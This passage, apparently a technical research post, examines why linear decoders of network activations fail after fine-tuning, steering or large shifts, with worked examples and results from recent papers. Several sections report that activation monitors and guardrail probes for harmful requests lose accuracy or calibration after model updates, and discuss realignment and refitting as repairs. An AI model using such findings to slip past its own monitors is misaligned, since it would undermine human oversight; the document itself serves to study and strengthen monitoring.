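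Suppose training changes the weights (w₁, w₂) from (2, 3) to (3, 2). The output is still 6x, but the hidden unit is now 3x, so the old decoder gives 9x and predicts a change that did not happen. If training instead changes the weights from (2, 3) to (2, 4), the output rises to 8x, but the decoder predicts no change because the hidden unit is still 2x.

More generally, let the output be Wh before training and W′h′ afterwards. Then

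y′ − y = W(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h′

The decoder predicts W(h′ − h) and omits (W′ − W)h′, the effect of the changed readout. When the weights change from (2, 3) to (3, 2), these two terms are 3x and −3x. When the weights change from (2, 3) to (2, 4), the terms are 0 and 2x. Steering does not change the later weights, so the omitted term is zero.

### Many networks with the same function

With several hidden units, the weights become matrices W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix Q,

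W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

so one layer can rotate, stretch or mix the hidden activations and the next can undo it. The old decoder W₂ then reads W₂Qh. This is still correct only if Qh and h differ in directions that the decoder ignores. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) derives a similar condition for linear decoders of neural activity to survive small changes in the neural code.

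*Not all solutions are created equal*, by Braun, Grant and Saxe, describes every pair of W₁ and W₂ that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on its training data. The paper distinguishes four overlapping types of solution. X stands for the training inputs.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Outputs in input directions absent from the training data | Hidden activations on the training data |
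|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Free | Almost arbitrary |
| Least squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Fixed | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Free | Fixed, except for rotations and reflections |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed | Fixed, except for rotations and reflections |

The hidden activations can form almost any pattern. In one example, Braun and colleagues arranged the activations for 16 items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task.

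In the one-unit network, all weights with w₁w₂ = 6 are least-squares solutions, including (0.1, 60). Only two of them have the minimum weight norm, (√6, √6) and (−√6, −√6), where √6 is about 2.45. A fixed decoder can fail even between these two, because when both weights change sign, the network's output stays at 6x but the decoder's prediction changes to −6x.

Braun and colleagues simulated random walks to test whether a decoder stays accurate as a network moves among equivalent solutions. At each step, they randomly changed the weights of a network with 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, in a way that kept or restored the lowest possible error. A decoder fitted at the start of a walk quickly became inaccurate, although the network still performed its task equally well.

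Neuroscientists call this representational drift, and they have observed it in several brain areas, where neural activity changes over days while behaviour stays stable. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) studies drift that comes from ordinary training rather than an artificial random walk, as the random choice of examples keeps changing the weights slightly. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) finds that inputs irrelevant to the task add to the drift.

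Some kinds of noise limit how far a network can drift. In the one-unit network, input noise is multiplied by 6 whatever the individual weights are, so it adds the same error to every solution. Noise of variance σ² in each weight adds an expected squared error of about σ²(w₁² + w₂²)x². The factor w₁² + w₂² is 12 when both weights are √6, 13 at (2, 3) and about 3,600 at (0.1, 60). Braun and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They also show that low error on new data does not restrict the hidden activations. Training that favours small weights should therefore limit drift, but it still allows rotations.

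### Why linear predictivity can mislead

Researchers often compare two networks by fitting a linear map from the hidden activations of one to those of the other, and take a high R² as a sign that the networks work alike. Suppose that, for an input x, one network has hidden activation 2x and output 6x, and another has hidden activation 5x and output −10x. Multiplying the first activation by 2.5 gives the second exactly, so R² is 1, but the outputs have opposite signs whenever x is nonzero.

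In Braun and colleagues' simulations, the R² for predicting one network's activations from another's was only slightly higher on average when the two networks computed the same function than when they computed different ones. R² depended more on the types of solution. Least-squares solutions predicted other networks' activations best, because they can retain information about the input that the task does not need. Predicting a least-squares solution's activations from those of a minimum-norm solution gave the lowest R², even when both networks computed the same function.

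### From linear to nonlinear networks

The hidden activations of a nonlinear network can change in fewer ways than those of a linear network without changing the network's function. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and rotating a layer of these units generally changes the output. Some changes still preserve the function exactly, such as reordering the units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, or splitting a unit into two copies that divide its outgoing weights between them. No complete description of the equivalent solutions exists for nonlinear networks in general.

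Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, while requiring every training image to keep its predicted class. The scores behind those classes could still change, so the function did not have to stay the same. But they could also make the similarities between hidden activations stop reflecting the task using only changes that cancel exactly, which keep the function the same.

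The warning from linear networks also applies to nonlinear networks, because their outputs do not determine their hidden activations either. Experiments are needed to measure how far ordinary fine-tuning moves those activations.

### Fixed decoders after real updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear decoders to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect four properties of a prompt, such as whether it is harmful or contains personal data. Duan then applied the decoders unchanged to altered versions of the models, in 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample. Storing the model at lower numerical precision reduced the decoders' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43–54%. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least this much in 57% of cases for the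 personal-data decoders and 8% for the decoders that detect requests a model should refuse.

In 42 cases that Duan checked, a new decoder fitted to the altered model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still there. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that refitting recovered less of the loss after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A fixed decoder's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a decoder refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

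Other decoders performed about as well after large changes in the features. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted decoders to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the decoders' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the decoder's weights and so could not affect its output.

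However, the AUROC measures only whether a decoder ranks inputs correctly. A decoder that outputs 9x instead of 6x ranks every input correctly but gets the size of every output wrong. Of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, Tsatsos's decoders flagged 29–42% in the base models and 38–68% in the models trained to imitate reasoning, with the same cut-off. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) also finds that refitting a decoder after a model update typically changes the AUROC by no more than 0.01, while the old cut-off no longer gives the intended rate of false alarms. A stable AUROC is therefore weak evidence that W(h′ − h) is accurate.

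These decoders also decode facts about the prompt rather than the network's behaviour. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) comes closer to predicting changes in function, because it uses probes from early in a model's training to forecast benchmark performance at later checkpoints. One type of probe kept an AUROC of about 0.75 up to the final checkpoint, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

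### A decoded change that does not carry the improvement

A decoder can also detect a real change in the features that accompanies a change in behaviour but doesn't cause it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model can solve these by adding the month's number to the offset (6 + 4 = 10). It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of all 1,074 questions, which had sums of up to 96.

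The model represents these numbers partly as positions on circles. For a circle of period T, the number n lies at

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

so with T = 10, the numbers 4 and 14 share a position. Todd and colleagues fitted linear decoders that read these Fourier coordinates from the activations. They then fine-tuned the model to bring its coordinates for the month and the offset at layer 18 closer to perfect circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning on the answers.

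To test whether the cleaner circles caused the improvement, they copied the circles' coordinates for each question from the fine-tuned model into the original one. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They then found the directions in which the two models' activations differed most and copied the activations along those directions instead.

| What they copied at layer 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
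| Nothing | 36.3% |
| Fourier coordinates for the month and the offset | 37.3% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2% |
| The direction of greatest difference | 49.2% |
| The 16 directions of greatest difference | 68.9% |
| The 64 directions of greatest difference | 73.0% |

The original model's later layers could therefore produce nearly all of the improvement when given the right activations. A decoder that learned to associate cleaner circles with better answers would correctly predict an improvement from fine-tuning but wrongly predict one from copying the circles.

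Copying the circles may have failed to transfer the improvement because they represented the month and the offset, while the improvement seems to depend mainly on a better representation of the sum. The offset explained 64% of the variance in the difference between the models' activations, and the sum explained 44%. But when Todd and colleagues replaced the activations along the 16 directions with their average over questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5%. When they averaged over questions with the same offset instead, accuracy was 22.2%, worse than in the original model. Copying circles for the sum might still have worked.

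A second task gave a similar result. Llama's line breaks in text of a fixed width missed the target by 13.5 characters on average. Fine-tuning a three-dimensional representation of the character count reduced this error to 7.3 characters, but copying just that representation into the original model reduced it only to 12.9.

### A feature that leaves the output but stays inside

In the opposite case, a feature disappears from the output while the hidden activations stay the same. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress 16 numbers into 4 hidden ones and reconstruct all 16. Each number is the strength of a feature, or zero if the feature is absent. They then trained the networks to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the others.

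With the compression step frozen, the AUROC for detecting B from its output fell from 0.853 to 0.504, about the level of guessing. The hidden activations could not change, so a linear decoder still detected B from them with an AUROC of 0.867. The decoder would have predicted exactly zero change, as it would when the weights go from (2, 3) to (2, 4), even though B could no longer be detected from its output. Restoring only the constant that the network adds before computing B's output brought the output's AUROC back to 0.820.

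When the compression step could also change, the linear decoder's AUROC fell to 0.511. Some information remained, since a more flexible decoder based on decision trees scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before the suppression. But adding a little noise to the hidden activations reduced that decoder's score to 0.502, so the remaining information was fragile.

A network can lose a feature from its hidden layer without being trained to remove it. Samanta and colleagues started from networks that no longer output B and trained only the other 15 outputs. The length of B's contribution to the hidden activations fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. B shares four hidden numbers with the other features but carries no information about their values, so it acts as interference, and training reduces it. These are tiny networks with independent features, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models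 behave the same way.

### What hidden and output features miss

Hidden activations don't reflect changes in later layers, and they can shift a lot without affecting the output if later layers cancel the shift. Final-layer activations have the same weakness if fine-tuning changes the output weights. Logits reflect any change in the next-token scores on the tested prompts, but they may not reveal what the network still contains, such as a suppressed feature that changing one number would restore.

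### When to realign or refit the decoder

Realignment keeps the old decoder and corrects its input. It requires no labels. Both networks are run on the same prompts, and a map A is fitted to bring the new network's activations h′ as close as possible to the old network's activations h. The old decoder is then applied to the mapped activations, giving W(Ah′) + b. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that decoders fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and that a linear map plus a constant restored them in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. In Duan's experiments, realignment repaired all 111 decoders that needed it. A decoder counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the decoders worse.

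Realignment suits decoders that read facts about the prompt, because those facts stay the same when the network changes. It doesn't work for predicting changes in function, because the better A maps the new activations onto the old ones, the closer the decoder's reading comes to the old network's output. The table shows this for the one-unit network, which starts with weights (2, 3) and outputs 6x.

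| New weights | True output | Fixed decoder | Realigned decoder | Decoder refitted to the new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 6x | 9x | 6x | 6x |
| (2, 4) | 8x | 6x | 6x | 8x |
| (4, 3) | 12x | 12x | 6x | 12x |

The realigned decoder always predicts 6x, so it is right only when the function has not changed. With weights (4, 3), realignment makes a correct prediction wrong. A possible compromise is to fit A only on prompts where the network's outputs have stayed the same, then use it on other prompts. This could work if the prompts used for fitting cover the directions in which the activations have shifted, and if the later layers have changed only to cancel that shift.

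Refitting the decoder gives the right answer in every row, but it requires measuring the altered network's behaviour, so it cannot replace a forecast. The refitted decoder can validly be used to estimate that network's behaviour on further prompts, and it is the natural starting point for forecasting the effects of later interventions, such as steering.

Refitting a decoder can introduce new errors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares fixed and refitted truth decoders across different wordings of a model's instructions, with no change to the model's weights. For one wording, both decoders scored 1.000 on trials involving an ally, the kind used for fitting. When the same trials involved a rival instead, the fixed decoder scored 0.986, while the refitted decoder scored 0.080 because it ranked nearly every pair of statements in the wrong order.

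## Large changes and curved representations

Steering leaves a network's later layers unchanged, but a forecast of its effect can still fail if the shift is too large for a linear rule. A standard result from calculus limits this error. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, apply it to a model's training, and it holds equally for a shift Δh in the hidden activations:

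‖f(h + Δh) − f(h) − J(h)Δh‖ ≤ ½L‖Δh‖²

Here f is the function that the remaining layers compute, and J(h) contains its slopes at h. L is an upper limit on how fast those slopes change anywhere on the straight line from h to h + Δh. For f(h) = h², the slope is 2h, which rises by 2 per unit of h, so L = 2. At h = 1, the bound is 0.01 for a step of 0.1 and 4 for a step of 2. These values equal the errors in the earlier example.

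This bound covers only forecasts that use the network's own slopes. A decoder's slopes W can also be wrong, so its error can be as large as

‖(J(h) − W)Δh‖ + ½L‖Δh‖²

When the shift doubles, the first term doubles and the second quadruples. Suppose there is one feature, the decoder's slope is off by 0.5, and L = 2. For a shift of size s, the two terms are 0.5s and s², which are equal at s = 0.5. For much larger shifts, a better decoder would reduce the bound only slightly.

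L is usually unknown for a large network, because finding it means checking the slopes at every point on the line. The bound is therefore mainly useful for showing how the error grows with the size of the shift.

### Units that switch on and off

The bound requires slopes that change gradually, but a ReLU unit's slope jumps. For example, suppose y = max(0, h − 1) and h = 2, so y is 1 and the slope is 1. Based on that slope, setting h to 0 should change y by −2. The actual change is −1, because the unit switches off at h = 1 and lowering h further has no effect.

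The slope is constant on each side of the jump, so ignoring the jump itself gives L = 0 and a bound of 0, but the error is 1. Rounding off the corner makes the bound valid again. But if the slope rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, L is at least 100 and the bound is at least ½ × 100 × 2² = 200, which is too large to be useful.

As in the earlier example of h²/4, a decoder fitted across the whole range does better. If the values of h are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the decoder's slope is 0.5, and it correctly predicts a change of −1.

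Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, splits the change in a ReLU unit's output into two parts. Let a be the unit's input, and let the gate G be 1 if a is positive and 0 otherwise, so that the output is Ga. If a changes to a′ and G to G′, then

G′a′ − Ga = G(a′ − a) + (G′ − G)a′

The first term is the change that would occur if the unit did not switch, and the second corrects for switching. In the example, a falls from 1 to −1 and G from 1 to 0, so the terms are −2 and +1.

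As long as no unit switches, a ReLU network computes a single linear formula plus a constant. Each pattern of active units defines a region with its own formula, and a large shift can cross many regions. Suppose a network adds up many units like the one above, with ten switching points per unit of h. Raising h by s then switches on about 10s units, which add about s/2 each on average. A prediction from the starting slope leaves out these additions, so its error is about 5s², the same as the ½Ls² error for a smooth curve with L = 10.

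A linear rule can work even when units switch. Sun asks whether one linear map on the features can reproduce the effect of changing the input. If the features are max(0, x) and max(0, −x), reversing the sign of x switches both units, but a linear map that swaps the two features reproduces the effect exactly. In another of Sun's examples, the only feature is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), and the change doubles x₁ and triples x₂. No unit switches, but the feature doubles on some inputs and triples on others, so multiplying it by a single factor can't reproduce the effect.

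Sun also tested ResNet-50 at three depths, on images with rotated colours and on blurred images, which gave only six cases. The number of units that switched did not significantly predict how well a linear map worked (a correlation of 0.49). The share of the change that came from switching predicted this better, with a correlation of −0.83, or −0.89 when Sun counted only the part that affected later outputs.

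### Exact linear maps for one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reproduces the final output vector of models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by multiplying the input's token vectors by a set of matrices, with a relative error of about one in a million. The matrices describe the output for one input but not how that output changes, so this accuracy doesn't imply that linear forecasts should work well.

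Golden gets a linear map for each input by running the model on it and freezing every non-linear factor at its value for that input. These factors are the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the gates in the activation functions. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies x by a gate that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as x grows. At x = 2 the gate is 0.88, so the frozen map is 0.88x.

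| Rule | Output at x = 2 | Change when x rises from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Swish itself | 1.76 | 1.10 |
| Frozen map, 0.88x | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| True slope at x = 2, giving 1.09x | 2.18 | 1.09 |

The frozen map gives the right output but underestimates the change, because it leaves out the gate's response to x. Taking smaller steps does not help, since the map's slope is wrong even at x = 2. The true slope predicts the change well but does not reproduce the output. In a transformer, freezing also fixes which tokens attention copies from, so the frozen map cannot predict the effect of an intervention that works by redirecting attention. Golden notes that the matrices are nearly exact only at the input they are computed for, and would be very different a short distance away.

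Linear maps of a network's response to small changes can predict well. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) built such maps for GPT-2 models and compressed them to 32 dimensions. They used the maps to predict how a small change at each layer would affect a final score for a concept such as toxicity or sentiment. In GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured effects ranked the layers almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 on every task shown. The average correlation was 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.81 in GPT-2-medium.

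The agreement held over a broad range of push sizes, but the test's design favoured a linear rule. Nettasinghe and Joseph made new maps for each prompt by slightly changing the network's activations. They also averaged the effects of upward and downward pushes, which can hide curvature, as in the earlier example of h².

### Straight and curved paths

Some concepts lie along a curve in the activations, so a direction that is right at one point becomes wrong further along. Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1). Going from January to February shifts the activations by about (−0.13, 0.5). Three such shifts from January end at about (0.6, 1.5), well outside the circle, instead of at April.

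Wurgaft and colleagues measured such curves in Llama 3.1 8B using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 principal components, averaged them over questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the average output probabilities, after taking the square root of each probability. Taking the square root makes the straight-line distance between two sets of outputs proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

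They then steered the model from one answer to another by replacing its activations with each of 50 points in turn, along either the activation curve or a straight line. The table shows how well each kind of distance in the activations matches distance along the behaviour curve. It also shows how far the steered outputs were from that curve on average, with lower values meaning closer to the model's natural behaviour.

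| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved through neighbouring answers in order along the curved path, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but jumped between non-neighbouring answers along the straight path. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

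Both paths start and end at the same activations, so their effects differ only in between. A linear forecast could therefore be right about fully replacing Monday with Thursday but wrong about moving halfway from one to the other.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse by searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the behaviour curve. The resulting paths matched the activation curve better than straight lines did. For weekdays, months and letters, the paths had an R² of 0.75–0.78, compared with 0.23–0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24. This test is not fully independent, because the search used only 32 of the 64 components they had used to fit the activation curve.

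The answers in all four tasks have a known order and appear directly in the output. Researchers have yet to test whether traits such as flattery or a tendency to refuse have similar curves.

### Non-linear interventions

An intervention can follow a curve if it changes a suitable non-linear coordinate. In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, Kim (2026) uses an invertible network g to convert the activations into new coordinates, changes one of them by α, and converts back:

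h → g⁻¹(g(h) + αe)

where e selects the coordinate. If g is linear, this is ordinary steering. For the circle of months, g could convert each point into its distance from the centre and its angle. Adding 90° to the angle then moves January to April and April to July. The first move shifts the activations by (−1, 1) and the second by (−1, −1), so no single steering vector could do both.

Kim tested the method on whether two chat models refuse requests. Changing the activations at one position per prompt had about as much effect as linear methods that changed hundreds or thousands of positions, and the total size of the changes was more than a hundred times smaller. The total was smaller mainly because the method made fewer changes. In Llama-3-8B, the single change had a length of 3.5, compared with an average of about 3.2 per position for the linear methods that add a vector.

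Better evidence for curvature is that the method lost nearly all of its effect when Kim restricted it to linear maps. The non-linear version worked well only in the middle layers, so it was not flexible enough to produce the effect in every layer. But Kim trained g on the results of interventions, so the method does not predict effects from unaltered activations alone.

### Shifts that ordinary inputs never produce

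A large shift can also activate parts of a network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Suppose again that y = max(0, h − 1), but h is now below 1 on every ordinary input. A decoder and a gradient would both predict that changing h has no effect, but raising h from 0 to 3 raises y from 0 to 2.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call shifts that activate such hidden pathways pernicious. Shifts in directions that do not affect later computation are harmless for most purposes. In their tests, three methods moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from each other: patching with average differences, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. Combining values copied from natural activations can also produce an activation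 outside the natural distribution. If the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with natural changes of activation. The prompts for Llama gave examples of English words with their Spanish translations, and those for Qwen gave examples of present tenses with their past tenses. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the example answers. The natural change is the difference between the last token's activations in the two versions. They then steered the models on the shuffled prompts to restore the correct task.

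The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The table gives each intervention's effect relative to copying the correct prompt's activations into the steered layer and every later one.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
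| Copying the correct prompt's activations | 1.4% | −1.5% |

Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the model's natural activations at that layer. But the small effect at natural size does not show that the response is curved. In Qwen, multiplying the small effect of 0.7% by 77 gives 54%, exactly the observed effect. In Llama, multiplying 1.7% by 26 gives 44%, about half the observed effect. A linear forecast can therefore work far outside the natural range in one model and fail in another. These calculations are rough because the small effects are uncertain. The study also covered only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

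The natural size of a change also depends on which inputs and tokens are compared. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a single typo rotates the activation vector at that token by 43° to 56° on average, with almost no change in length. Rotating a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by 2R sin(θ/2), which is between 0.73R and 0.94R here, so a natural change can be almost as long as the activation vector. The effect fades to below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a change of typical size at one token may be unusual at another.

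### Small changes that grow during training

Training can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 77 million weights, changed the weights at one checkpoint by about one part in 100,000, and continued training the original and changed versions on the same data. After 200 steps, the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token 36% of the time, although their average loss was nearly the same. Many of these disagreements came from near-ties, where a small change in the logits can put a different token first.

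A sensitivity score, based on the slopes of the training step, is meant to identify checkpoints after which two versions of a network will separate. In three training runs, the versions separated more after a high-scoring checkpoint than after a low-scoring one, but the checkpoints also differed in learning rate and stage of training. Across ten checkpoints, the score had a correlation of 0.64 with the final difference between the two versions' updates, while the learning rate alone had a correlation of 0.98.

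Liu and colleagues also predicted the results for each of three training runs from the other two. Adding the score to simple measures such as the learning rate reduced the prediction error by 4% and 6% for two kinds of later change, and increased it by 3% and 4% for two others. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only three runs the p-value could not have been below 0.25, so the results do not rule out a small benefit.

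Liu and colleagues caution that the error bound does not justify extending a local slope over 200 training steps. Their experiments used random changes during pretraining, but the same caution applies to forecasting fine-tuning from slopes measured at its start.

### Checks before relying on a forecast

The most direct way to check whether the response is linear is to run the altered network on a small sample of prompts at several intervention sizes, including the largest one planned. If the response is linear, dividing each measured change by the size of the shift gives a constant. Guo and colleagues varied latent strengths and showed that gradients can become unreliable as steps grow. Ong and colleagues use a single slope per side effect, which relies on a nearly linear response within the tested range.

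It helps to test both directions and keep the results separate. For a step of size s along one direction, they give an estimate of the curvature:

[f(h + s) + f(h − s) − 2f(h)] / s²

The scaled second difference, [f(h + s) − 2f(h) + f(h − s)]/s², measures how much a function f bends around h over steps of size s. For f(h) = h², it is 2 at every step size. For f(h) = max(0, h − 1) at h = 2, it is 0 when s = 0.5 and 0.25 when s = 2, so a test that used only small steps would miss the point where the unit switches off, at h = 1.

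Grant and colleagues checked whether a shift was natural by comparing the distance between altered and ordinary activations with the distance between two separate samples of ordinary activations. Total distance can hide an unusual shift in a direction where the activations vary little. For example, a shift of 0.1 is minor along a principal component with a standard deviation of 2, but is ten standard deviations along one with a standard deviation of 0.01. The forecast can still be right after an unnatural shift, but a good score on ordinary inputs is then little reason to trust it.

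Finally, one can hold out one type of intervention entirely. For example, one can use steering to choose the decoder, its layer and its penalty, then test the forecasts on ablation with shifts of similar size.
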